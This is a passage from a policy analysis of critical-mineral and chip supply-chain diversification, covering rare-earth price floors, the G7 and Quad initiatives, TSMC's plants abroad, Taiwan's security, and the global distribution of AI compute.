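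The floor also means that competitors could not drive MP Materials out of business by cutting prices. At full capacity the company would produce about 6,500 tonnes a year, which Deese and colleagues put at 10 to 15 per cent of current world supply. While the price is below $110 a kilogram, a further fall of $10 a kilogram would cost the US government $65 million a year. The world's other producers, most of them Chinese, sell six to nine times as much and would lose proportionally more revenue.

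This comparison makes the price floor look somewhat better than it is, because Chinese magnet makers would gain from cheaper material. Deese and colleagues also warn that China could flood the market and leave the US government with the bill, so the government has in effect exchanged a risk of shortage for a risk to its budget.

Their main objection is that the deal helps only one company. A potential competitor would face the same low prices without a guarantee, so the floor may discourage a second American producer from entering the market. They would prefer price insurance that any producer could compete for, with a limit on the volume covered. Two other companies want to mine and process NdPr in the United States, but both are probably years from commercial production, so a competition held in 2025 might have had only one serious bidder.

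A government could also help pay for the plant. For a typical rare-earth refinery outside China, the IEA calculates that price support raises the annual rate of return by 2.4 percentage points and costs the government about $18 million a year. An upfront grant raises it by 1.3 points for $3.5 million a year. Each additional point of return costs $7.5 million a year with price support and $2.7 million with a grant. But a grant gives no further help if the price collapses after the plant opens, which is when the European gallium producers stopped producing.

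### Guaranteed buyers

A producer with an offtake agreement, a contract for its future output, can show a bank evidence of sales before it builds the plant. How much this helps depends on the price clause. If the buyer only promises to pay the market price, the producer has a customer but could still lose money. If the price is fixed, the buyer risks paying more than its competitors.

The MP Materials deal goes further than most offtake agreements. The Department of Defense must buy all the magnets from the 10X plant for ten years, unless it lets commercial customers have them. It also guarantees the plant at least $140 million a year in earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, rising annually. If the plant earned $100 million, the government would add $40 million. If it earned $200 million from sales to other customers, MP Materials would pay the government the first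 $30 million above $140 million and half of the remaining $30 million, a total of $45 million.

Such a guarantee can be valuable even if the government never buys a magnet. Magnetics Magazine's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Public-Private Partnership with the Department of Defense* reports that two banks committed $1 billion of financing as part of the same package. The plant should open in late 2028. MP Materials' chief executive, Jim Litinsky, told investors in November 2026 that customers had already contracted for its full capacity.

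Smaller buyers may need to combine their orders. If a refinery needs orders for 1,000 tonnes a year to be viable and each of ten manufacturers needs 100, none of them can support it alone, but a joint purchasing group could sign for the whole amount. Members will be tempted to leave when Chinese metal becomes cheaper, so the contract has to commit them to keep buying from the refinery even then.

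The group also needs to know how much its members will use. UK Parliament's *Critical minerals* (2026), a committee report, urges the British government to pool demand with its allies. But the committee complains that it can't tell which capabilities the government wants to protect, and it lists the volume of minerals those capabilities require as an open question. It expects alternative supplies to take ten to fifteen years to develop.

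### Stockpiles and origin rules

A stockpile gives buyers time to find another supplier, but it doesn't add refining capacity. If China supplies nearly all of a metal, most of the stockpile will probably come from China too.

Governments can nevertheless use stockpiles to support new producers by buying from them when prices are low, but the effect is temporary. If a group of countries stores six months' worth of a metal and spreads the purchases over two years, its demand rises by 25 per cent for those two years and then drops back, just as new refineries may be opening.

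The purchases can also hurt allies. The United States is setting up a strategic reserve with a $10 billion loan from its Export-Import Bank. Deese and colleagues note that the reserve could compete with European and Asian manufacturers for scarce material and raise their costs, while American diplomats ask their governments to join a minerals trading bloc.

Origin rules require certain buyers to avoid a particular country or to limit its share of their purchases. From January 2027, for example, American defence law will bar most military contractors from using neodymium magnets if any stage of production, from mining onwards, took place in China. Such a rule splits the market in two and makes non-Chinese metal more expensive. The higher price supports new refineries at the buyers' expense, without any payment from the government.

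That cost often adds little to the price of the final product. The IEA estimates that tripling the price of rare earths would add 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a magnet looks the same wherever its neodymium was refined, and buyers several steps down the chain may not know who refined it.

### FORGE and the proposed trading bloc

In February 2026, the United States launched the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE) at a meeting attended by 54 countries and the European Union, according to *Quad's big critical minerals push* (Hilotin, 2026). FORGE replaced the Biden-era Minerals Security Partnership. At the same meeting, Vice President JD Vance proposed a much more demanding arrangement, a trading bloc whose members would use adjustable tariffs to maintain minimum prices.

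Unlike the MP Materials contract, a floor of this kind brings in government revenue instead of requiring government spending. If the bloc sets a minimum of $110 for NdPr and Chinese material arrives at $70, customs officers add a tariff of $40, so buyers inside the bloc pay $110 whichever producer they choose. The floor also protects every producer in the bloc, which answers the complaint that the American government has favoured a single firm.

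The cost moves to manufacturers and falls very unevenly among them. Rare earths make up around 40 per cent of the cost of a permanent magnet, so a price rise from $70 to $110 would make magnets about 23 per cent more expensive to produce inside the bloc. Chinese magnet makers could still buy their material for $70. A carmaker could easily absorb the difference, but a magnet maker could lose its customers to Chinese competitors. To prevent this, the bloc would also need tariffs on imported magnets, and perhaps on motors containing them.

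By June 2026 negotiations were running into problems over cost and governance, according to Reuters, and the mining industry was divided too. Miningmx's *G7 divided on US proposal for critical minerals price floor* (2026) reports that European governments were resisting a plan that relied on an AI pricing model the Pentagon had developed.

Their reluctance is understandable, because whoever sets the reference price decides how much money passes from manufacturers to mines and refineries. European and Japanese industry would pay much of it, and American and Australian mining companies would be among the main recipients. If the United States also controlled the pricing model, its allies would become less dependent on Chinese refineries but would give an American agency a say in their factories' costs. A jointly run model with published rules would address the concern about American control,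 but not the concern about cost.

Supporters can reply that today's low price leaves out the risk that supply will be cut off. The IEA calls the extra cost of diverse supply a "mineral security premium" and compares it to the cost of insurance, which governments, companies and consumers could share. This argument is persuasive for rare earths, where the premium is small relative to the value of the finished goods, but less so for battery minerals, because tripling their prices would add about 5 per cent to the price of electric vehicles and storage systems.

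### The Quad announcement

The four Quad countries have concentrated on finance, starting with the $20 billion goal in their framework of May 2026. At a meeting in Manila on 17 November, President Trump announced that they had signed several further agreements meant to prevent any single foreign supplier from coercing them. The countries' export credit agencies, which lend and insure to support foreign trade, were due to meet in Tokyo the next day. Hilotin also mentions $10 million for minerals recycling, a very small part of the $20 billion.

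Trump said that the United States would catch up with China in rare-earth production "within 10 months". Current output makes this very unlikely. MP Materials produced 1,018 tonnes of NdPr in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about 4,000 tonnes a year, and even at full capacity it would supply at most about 15 per cent of today's world total. Deese and colleagues expect the company's 10X plant to supply 2 to 3 per cent of the world's magnets.

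### The G7 target

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, has set the most specific goal. For rare earths and permanent magnets, its leaders' June 2026 declaration on critical minerals aims to reduce their dependence on any single supplier outside the G7 and its partner countries to under 60 per cent by 2030. The leaders hope to reach 50 per cent as soon as possible after that. They also asked their ministers to set a target for other critical minerals before the end of 2026.

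Even with the largest supplier's share at 60 per cent, supply would remain highly concentrated. That share alone contributes 60² = 3,600 points to the HHI, twice the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. If one other supplier provided the rest, the index would be 5,200. A 60 per cent share would still be a considerable improvement on 90 per cent, which contributes 8,100 points.

The target also covers only what the group buys, not what the world produces. Suppose China makes 85 of every 100 tonnes, and the G7 and its partners use 30. If they buy all 15 tonnes produced elsewhere, only half of their supply is Chinese, and they have met even their more ambitious goal. But world production is as concentrated as before, and all other countries now depend on China for their entire supply. The group has made itself more secure partly by making those countries less secure, which only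 new refineries outside China can avoid.

The wording would also let a member depend on a single American company, as would the Pax Silica Declaration. And because rare earths are not interchangeable, measuring the share by weight could be misleading. Large purchases of neodymium from Australia or the United States could hide an almost complete dependence on China for dysprosium, which magnets need in much smaller amounts to withstand heat. MP Materials expected to begin commercial production of dysprosium and terbium only in the last quarter of 2026.

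In the declaration, the leaders are cautious about how to reach the target. They "continue to explore" price floors, quotas, joint purchasing and subsidies that cover a price gap, and say that any such measures should take account of public finances and the effects on manufacturers. They promise to build up stockpiles at home and to warn each other of shortages, but not to share stocks. A system for tracing the origin of minerals will start with lithium and nickel, although the 60 per cent target applies to rare earths. The alliance they created to coordinate the work is non-binding.

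The leaders point to 195 projects, worth 64 billion euros, announced since the start of 2026. These could change the market substantially if they reach production, but mines and refineries often take many years to go from announcement to a product that customers accept.

### Japan after 2010

Japan has tried most of these remedies for longer than any other country. In September 2010 its coast guard detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands, and Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan were disrupted for about two months. China then supplied about 90 per cent of Japan's rare-earth imports. The government responded with a package of about 100 billion yen for foreign mines, recycling, substitutes and stockpiles.

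Japan's most important investment was in Lynas, an Australian mining company building a refinery in Malaysia. In 2011 the trading company Sojitz and a state agency now called the Japan Organization for Metals and Energy Security provided $250 million in loans and equity. In return, Japanese customers received a long-term claim on part of the output. The deal combined finance, ore and buyers, which are the hardest things for a new refinery to bring together.

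Rare-earth prices soared in 2011 but soon fell steeply. Lynas nearly failed, but its Japanese lenders kept it going by postponing repayments and reducing the interest. Molycorp, the American company that then owned Mountain Pass, had no comparable lender and went bankrupt in 2015. Patient lending doesn't explain the whole difference, because the companies also had different debts and technical problems. Still, both faced the same fall in prices, and Lynas later became the largest producer of separated rare earths outside China.

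Within about a decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports had fallen to around 60 per cent. The G7 now hopes to get close to that level in four years, and has the advantage that Lynas and MP Materials already have working plants. But Japan remained almost entirely dependent on China for heavy rare earths, and Lynas produced its first dysprosium in Malaysia only in 2025. Diversification has not protected Japan from pressure either. Hilotin reports that China has again halted shipments to Japan after a diplomatic dispute, this time of some minerals used in the aerospace, defence and semiconductor industries.

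### Gallium from alumina plants

Gallium should be easier to diversify than rare earths. When a plant dissolves bauxite to make alumina, which is then made into aluminium, about 70 per cent of the gallium dissolves too and builds up in the liquid, which the plant reuses. Most alumina plants don't recover this gallium, so output could grow a great deal without any increase in aluminium production. AlCircle's *Gallium faces growing pressure as aluminium production shifts to recycling* argues that because gallium is a by-product, its output depends on demand for aluminium and not on gallium's own price, but that would be true only if every alumina plant already recovered its gallium.

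The owners of alumina plants have had little reason to recover gallium, because it takes a lot of work and earns very little for a large alumina business. In June 2025 Eurasian Resources Group announced that it would produce 12 tonnes of gallium a year at its Pavlodar plant in Kazakhstan, later rising to 15, according to Project Blue's *Kazakhstan lifts gallium export duties*. Fifteen tonnes would bring in less than $9 million a year at the average American import price for 2025, and about $2 million at the August 2016 price.

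Not every plant has suitable feedstock. The Norwegian company Hydro has said that its alumina from Brazil contains very little gallium, according to AlCircle's *China restricts gallium and germanium exports, Europe explores boosting domestic production*. Market participants quoted in the article doubted that producing gallium outside China would be viable, although some believed that smelters could recover such by-products with only a small increase in costs.

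The new projects are still small. Pavlodar planned to produce its first gallium in the last quarter of 2026. The Greek company Metlen has produced an initial five kilograms at its alumina plant, according to Metalnomist. In October 2025, the White House announced that the United States would invest in a larger gallium plant in Western Australia, with a capacity of 100 tonnes a year.

Supporting a plant of that size would be cheap by the standards of industrial policy. If the market price fell $200 a kilogram below the price the plant needed, a price guarantee on all 100 tonnes would cost $20 million a year, which several governments could share. If governments can't diversify the supply of gallium, they are unlikely to succeed with the other minerals.

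### Synthetic graphite

A buyer can also try to avoid relying on a concentrated supply by switching materials. For battery makers, synthetic graphite looks safer than natural graphite because it is made from petroleum coke, a by-product of oil refining that is abundant in many countries.

In practice, the switch has deepened dependence on China. According to figures Akimitsu collected, more than a fifth of raw natural graphite comes from outside China, compared with less than a tenth of the material that replaces it. Switching adds less dependence than these figures suggest, because natural graphite needs processing before it can go into a battery, and China does nearly all of that too. But a company using natural graphite could at least send African ore to a new processing plant outside China.

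Petroleum coke turns into graphite only after long heating at nearly 3,000 degrees Celsius, which takes specialised furnaces and a great deal of electricity. Chinese companies have built enormous numbers of these furnaces, often where power is cheap. A competitor therefore faces the same higher costs and risk of a price collapse as any other new refiner, and would need the same guarantees.

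## Diversifying chip and electronics manufacturing

New mineral refineries outside China mostly belong to companies that compete with Chinese ones. But in chipmaking, the largest programme of new plants outside Taiwan belongs to TSMC, which already dominates the industry, so a country can gain a modern chip plant and still depend on the same supplier.

Governments use the word "diversification" for three different changes in manufacturing:

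| Change | Example | Risk it mainly reduces | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same firm builds in a second country | TSMC in Arizona | war, blockade or earthquake at the original site | the firm's market power |
| A second firm learns to do the same step | Intel or Samsung making chips that TSMC would otherwise make | market power, or one firm's technology failing | a regional disaster, if the firms' plants are close together |
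| A firm moves final assembly | AI servers assembled in Mexico | tariffs on the finished product, or pressure from the former host government | loss of any chip or part inside it |

A second site run by the same firm can make supply more secure, although only a second firm adds an independent supplier. Earthquakes alone would hardly justify the expense. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its equipment running again within ten hours. A war or blockade could stop deliveries for months, so a TSMC plant in Arizona mainly protects against conflict. It could also keep supplying American buyers if a future Taiwanese government restricted exports.

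### TSMC in Arizona, Japan and Germany

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations, though the number doesn't measure any particular part of the chip. TSMC's newest process in volume production is 2 nm, which it so far runs only in Taiwan. The next full generation, A14, should reach volume production in 2028.

| TSMC plant | Process | Status in early December 2026 |
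|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 4 nm | volume production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second | 3 nm | installing equipment; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | 2 nm and its successor A16 | under construction; production due by the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fifth | no process confirmed | construction began on 4 December 2026; no production date |
| Kumamoto (Japan), first | 12 nm and older | volume production since late 2024 |
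| Kumamoto, second | 3 nm | production due in 2028 |
| Dresden (Germany) | 12 nm and older | under construction; production due from late 2027 |

A finished building may still be years from producing chips. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that TSMC completed the structure of its second Arizona plant in 2025, about two years before volume production. Engineers must install the machines and get the line to make usable chips consistently, and each customer must approve its own designs there.

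TSMC's first Arizona plant took nearly five years to reach production, compared with about two for a typical plant in Taiwan, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*. Labour problems and rising costs contributed to the delay. TSMC has since become faster, though the page about the project's subsidy from NIST, the US standards agency, still gives the government's earlier estimate of 2028 for the second plant's start. In 2024 TSMC's American president said that early yields (the proportion of chips that work) in Arizona were slightly better than at comparable plants in Taiwan, although many people had feared that yields would be an obstacle.

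TSMC's planned spending in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. President Trump said at a December ceremony that the total was $365 billion, but TSMC told reporters it had not changed since July. The site should eventually have 12 plants for making and packaging chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

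Even then, most of TSMC's advanced production would stay in Taiwan. City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* says that Arizona will have around 30 per cent of the company's capacity at 2 nm and beyond once the announced plants are complete. If the rest were all in Taiwan, the concentration index for that capacity would fall from 10,000 to 5,800 when measured by location but stay at 10,000 when measured by owner.

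TSMC is also still expanding in Taiwan. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a report on the company's October 2026 earnings call, TSMC plans to build 13 advanced chipmaking and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, so about 70 per cent of the new plants would be in Taiwan.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* attributes 90 per cent of the world's advanced chip production to TSMC. People often give that figure as Taiwan's share, which is harder to state because Arizona now makes 4 nm chips and because the share depends on which generations count as advanced.

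The plants in Japan and Germany began with a different purpose. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) describes the first Kumamoto plant as adding capacity for image sensors, and the Dresden plant as serving carmakers and industry. Dresden is planned to produce a substantial 40,000 wafers a month, but none will carry the main processor of a frontier AI system. Of TSMC's plants in Japan, only the second Kumamoto plant, at 3 nm, would be able to make recent AI chips.

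Producing abroad costs TSMC more. 张 reports that the company expects its overseas plants to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points over the next few years. On 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, 2 points is about $3.5 billion. TSMC can easily absorb this, since its gross margin in the third quarter was 66.4 per cent, and it may pass some of the cost on to customers. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* reports that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said prices would depend on where chips are made as well as on the technology.

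### A second firm at the leading edge

Spreading TSMC's plants across several countries has not weakened its bargaining power over customers. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes the company as increasingly open about the power it gets from its technology and scale. An American chip designer that dislikes TSMC's prices can't get better terms by ordering from TSMC's Arizona plants. It needs a rival manufacturer, and there are three main candidates.

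Samsung makes 2 nm chips in South Korea and has built a plant in Taylor, Texas, where it planned to start 2 nm production in 2026. In July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract from Tesla, which gave the Texas plant the large customer it had lacked. But TrendForce, a market research firm, put Samsung's share of contract chipmaking at about 7 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, against 71 per cent for TSMC. Customers' doubts about its yields have held Samsung back more than a lack of factories.

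In October 2025, Intel's most advanced process, 18A, which is roughly comparable to TSMC's 2 nm, entered volume production in Arizona. Intel's finance chief said that month that yields were good enough to meet demand but too low for normal profit margins. The plant adds a second American source of advanced chips, but it has mostly made Intel's own processors, so it does not yet give Nvidia or AMD a proven alternative to TSMC.

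Japan's government is paying most of the cost of Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido with technology from IBM. Rapidus produced its first working 2 nm transistors in July 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. By July 2025, the government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen and planned to raise the total to about 2.9 trillion. Rapidus would be a new supplier, but it has never run a commercial plant, and its first products would arrive when TSMC is about to move on to its A14 process.

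That gap is hard to close. Wei says that developing a new generation, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years. Asked about rivals in July 2026, TSMC's management said that money and political support matter less than technology, manufacturing skill and customers' trust, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Samsung's long struggle to win orders supports this claim, though TSMC, as the market leader, has an interest in making it.

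TSMC may end up running a newcomer's plant. In October Wei said TSMC was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, the chip plant Elon Musk plans to build. Wei said the partnership could take different forms, but TSMC would have to run any plant involved. On those terms, the project would add another TSMC site rather than a competitor. An independent rival would still need ASML's lithography machines.

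India's projects mostly involve chips other than AI accelerators. Tata Electronics and Taiwan's Powerchip are building a plant at Dholera in Gujarat for about $11 billion, with a planned capacity of 50,000 wafers a month. It will make chips at 28 nm and older, which go into cars, displays and power supplies. It could help in a shortage like the one at Nexperia, but it can't make AI accelerators. It may also get too few orders, because TSMC sees weak demand for older chips outside a few specialities, such as power management and image sensors. Other Indian projects test and package chips, including a large memory plant that Micron has built at Sanand.

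### Packaging and server assembly

Advanced packaging has moved more slowly than chipmaking. TSMC did not begin early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona until 2026, and GeekRadar reports that the company has not said which chips the plant will handle or when. Amkor, an American packaging company, began building a $7 billion site nearby in October 2025 and hopes to start production in early 2028. Intel already has advanced packaging lines in New Mexico and is expanding in Malaysia. SK hynix plans to package high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Indiana from 2028.

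Intel is the most interesting of these, because its packaging technology could compete with TSMC's. TSMC's managers told analysts in July that they did not see this as a threat, because packaging capacity was short and more of it from competitors would help TSMC sell more wafers. If they are right, a second packaging firm would relieve the packaging chokepoint but lead customers to buy more from TSMC at the previous step, chip fabrication.

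Server assembly is much easier to move. It needs skilled workers, power for testing and a good supply of parts, but no lithography machines. A company can equip a plant in a year or two. Foxconn said in October 2024 that it was building the world's largest plant for Nvidia's GB200 servers in Mexico, where Wiwynn also assembles servers. In April 2025 Nvidia announced plans to make AI supercomputers in Texas, with Foxconn in Houston and Wistron near Dallas. Taiwanese firms have also expanded in Malaysia and Thailand.

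In September 2026, Taiwan's economics ministry said a further $20 billion of planned investment in the United States would come mainly from chip companies, their suppliers and makers of AI servers, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026).

A server assembled in Houston or Guadalajara may still contain the same Taiwanese processor and Korean memory. Moving assembly can protect a buyer from a tariff on servers or from Chinese pressure on factories in China, but the new plant can't keep producing servers if the processors stop arriving.

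### An Arizona chip that still depends on Taiwan and South Korea

In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer made in Phoenix for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. Blackwell needs TSMC's advanced packaging, and Arizona had no plant that could do it, so the wafers had to be sent to Taiwan. There TSMC adds the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of which comes from South Korea. The finished units then go to a server assembler, perhaps in Texas, and on to an American data centre.

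Each accelerator needs a processor, its memory and a place on a packaging line, so the scarcest of the three limits output:

finished accelerators = min(processors, memory, packaging)

Suppose the world normally makes 100 accelerators a month. Arizona makes 30 of the processors and Taiwan 70. South Korea supplies memory for 80 accelerators and other countries for 20, and Taiwan does all the packaging except where the table says otherwise. If no one has any stocks, the results are:

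| Situation | Processors | Memory | Packaging | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Taiwan cut off, no packaging elsewhere | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Taiwan cut off, packaging for 20 elsewhere | 30 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Taiwan cut off, packaging for 50 elsewhere | 30 | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| South Korea cut off | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |

In this example, the Arizona plant is useless during a blockade of Taiwan until someone elsewhere can package its chips. The first 30 units of packaging outside Taiwan would therefore help far more than another wafer plant. Beyond 30 units, more packaging adds nothing unless chipmaking outside Taiwan also grows.

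The example overstates how much memory would be available. Micron produces much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so a blockade would also remove some of the supply that doesn't come from South Korea. On the other hand, factories in Arizona could keep making wafers and store them, which would shorten the shortage if the blockade ended or a packaging plant opened elsewhere. Buyers could also keep using the accelerators they already had.

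The Australian Institute of International Affairs expects that Pax Silica, if it succeeds, will create an end-to-end supply chain insulated from Chinese interference. Pax Silica's members and partners cover the necessary steps, but as long as the chain runs through Taiwan, a Chinese blockade could disrupt it, even if every government along the chain is friendly.

### Subsidies, tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

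Governments have used grants, tax credits and threats to bring plants to their territory. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the United States offered TSMC up to $6.6 billion in direct funding, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC Announces Updates for TSMC Arizona*. It awarded Samsung about $4.7 billion and Intel almost $7.9 billion. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's remaining support into a government stake of about 10 per cent. Germany promised 5 billion euros for the Dresden plant, about half its cost, and Japan promised up to 1.2 trillion yen for the two Kumamoto plants.

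The American tax credit may matter more than the grants. In 2025 Congress raised it from 25 to 35 per cent of eligible investment but kept the rule that construction must begin by the end of 2026. If a $20 billion plant qualified in full, the credit would be worth $7 billion, more than TSMC's whole grant. TSMC began work on its fifth plant less than four weeks before that deadline.

Tariffs work through the fear of future costs as well as the costs themselves. In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, exempting those for American data centres, and warned that a broader tariff might follow. The same month it reached a trade and investment arrangement with Taiwan, under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States and Taiwan's government would support up to another $250 billion with credit guarantees.

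The arrangement rewards Taiwanese chipmakers for building plants in America. During construction, a company may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the special chip tariffs. After completion, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. A company with American capacity for 100,000 wafers a year could then import another 150,000, so 40 per cent of its tariff-free supply would come from American plants. It could keep the higher allowance only by starting new projects.

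The allowance does not cover every tariff. In July 2026 the United States announced new duties on imports from 60 economies, including 10 per cent on certain Taiwanese goods. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) reports that the final rate depends on an American investigation into alleged excess capacity in Taiwanese manufacturing. A company that has already promised billions of dollars can't be sure that its tariff relief will last.

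Accounts differ on how much these policies explain TSMC's expansion. The Commerce Department presents the extra $100 billion announced in July as a result of the January agreement. Wei gave more weight to demand from American customers and said that the construction schedule would depend on the market. Demand probably explains the scale of the expansion, since TSMC is also adding 3 nm plants in Tainan, where no American subsidy or tariff rewards it. Policy is probably the better explanation for why so much of the construction is in Arizona, where costs are higher.

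Pax Silica has had little to do with this diversification. TSMC chose Arizona in 2020, Kumamoto in 2021 and Dresden in 2023, and had promised $165 billion for Arizona nine months before the coalition existed. The coalition's proposed fund of $250 million is about 0.15% of that Arizona budget. Each government has bargained with TSMC alone, and the company can use one country's offer to get a better one from another. A coalition could help limit this competition or decide which member should build the missing packaging plants, but Pax Silica has no common rules on chip subsidies.

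### Taiwan's security

Many Taiwanese people believe that their chip industry protects them, which they call the "silicon shield". China might hesitate to attack an island whose factories its own economy needs, and the United States has a strong reason to defend those factories. On this view, each advanced plant that moves to Arizona slightly weakens the US reason to defend Taiwan.

After TSMC's July announcement, the government said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). The government relies on the "N-2" principle, under which companies may take abroad only technology at least two generations behind Taiwan's best. In the legislature on 8 December 2026, the opposition legislator Liu Shu-pin asked what legal force the principle had. 報新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026)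 reports that Wu Cheng-wen, the science and technology minister, acknowledged that it was not in any written rule. Premier Cho Jung-tai called it a tacit understanding between government and industry.

Wu said that Taiwan was keeping to the principle because it would have moved to 1.4 nm by the time Arizona made 3 nm chips. According to TSMC's schedule, this is true only for trial production. Arizona should start volume production at 3 nm in 2027, while Taiwan is scheduled to start volume production of A14, the 1.4 nm process, in 2028. For at least a few months, Taiwan would be one generation ahead in volume production.

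Liu also worried that companies could leave if Taiwan became unstable, since no law would punish them. Wu replied that the government has a representative on TSMC's board and that the company would find it hard to reproduce its Taiwanese way of working elsewhere. TSMC is building most of its new plants in Taiwan, which supports that reply for now. A shortage of engineers could become a problem sooner. Taiwan produces about 5,000 graduates a year with advanced degrees related to semiconductors. Wu admitted that this was too few, and the overseas plants need experienced people as well.

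American officials see the new plants as a benefit to Taiwan. Raymond Greene, who heads the de facto American embassy in Taipei, called the July investment a sign of confidence in relations between the two sides, according to Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026). In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued more bluntly that the United States could hardly defend Taiwan if it had to get chips for its own weapons from there.

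Lutnick has a point, because a country that loses its chip supply at the start of a war would struggle to fight it. But with chip plants at home, the United States would also suffer less if it stayed out of a war over Taiwan. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether defending Taiwan would keep its factories running. If a war would stop them whatever the United States did, protecting the chip supply would give Americans little reason to fight once the war had begun, and Taiwan would lose less protection than it fears by letting some plants move abroad. If a quick American response could keep the factories running, Taiwan would lose more by moving them.

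## Access to compute for members, partners and outsiders

TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, but 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Governments that join Pax Silica often hope for a larger share, but what they would gain depends on the kind of access they get.

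### Four kinds of access

A country can have access to compute in four ways:

- Owning: its government or companies own the chips.
- Hosting: the chips are on its territory, but a foreign company owns them.
- Renting: its companies pay for time on chips that someone else owns, often in another country.
- Frontier-scale access: its developers can use enough linked chips, for long enough, to train a frontier model.

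The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for China's Alibaba in a data centre of the Malaysian group YTL, in the state of Johor. If so, Malaysia hosted the compute and a Chinese company used it. Statistics that credit those chips to Malaysia are a poor guide to what Malaysian developers can use.

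In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) make a similar distinction for the whole supply chain. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but find only one on Swiss territory. Vietnam's companies hold one position, while its territory hosts four. They add that neither headquarters nor territory is enough to give a government control. A host government can refuse a building permit or a grid connection, but the foreign owner chooses the customers, and the owner's home government may forbid the owner to serve some of them. A company that rents compute has the weakest position, since it can lose access when a contract ends or a rule changes.

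Renting can nevertheless be enough to train a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It estimates the compute of five leading developers at the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, an accelerator introduced in 2022:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
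|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These figures include chips used for research and for serving users, so a single training run needs far fewer. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve users. The threshold for frontier-scale access keeps rising. If the largest training runs keep quadrupling in size every year, a cluster that is just big enough today will have a sixteenth of the necessary capacity in two years. OpenAI has kept up by expanding about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. A government that buys one large cluster and then stops will have frontier-scale access only briefly.

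### Where the compute is

Epoch AI has measured the distribution of compute in several ways, and each has a different gap.

| Measure | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips have gone since 2022, from customs and production records | United States 72%, China about 10% | does not show who owns or uses them |
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | United States about 75%, China 15% | includes only a small part of the world's clusters |
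| Ownership of AI chips, end of 2025 | five American companies 71% | covers only five chip designers' products |

On the customs-based figures, the concentration index by country is at least 72² + 10² = 5,284, nearly three times the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The five companies in the last row are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, whose share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share in the table is close to the American share of chip deliveries only by coincidence, because the five companies have data centres in many countries, and other American companies, such as SpaceX, also own large numbers of chips.

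American allies have surprisingly little AI computing power. Germany, Japan and France were long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing but now have marginal shares of AI clusters, according to Epoch AI. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the single site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

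*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the cluster data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity in March 2025, although the researchers thought the distribution by country was broadly right. The data are less complete for China, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. China would then have roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

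None of these measures sorts all compute by the nationality of the final user. Chips that a Chinese developer rents in Johor count towards Malaysia's share and don't count as smuggled. China's access is therefore greater than its 10 per cent share suggests, though nobody can say by how much.

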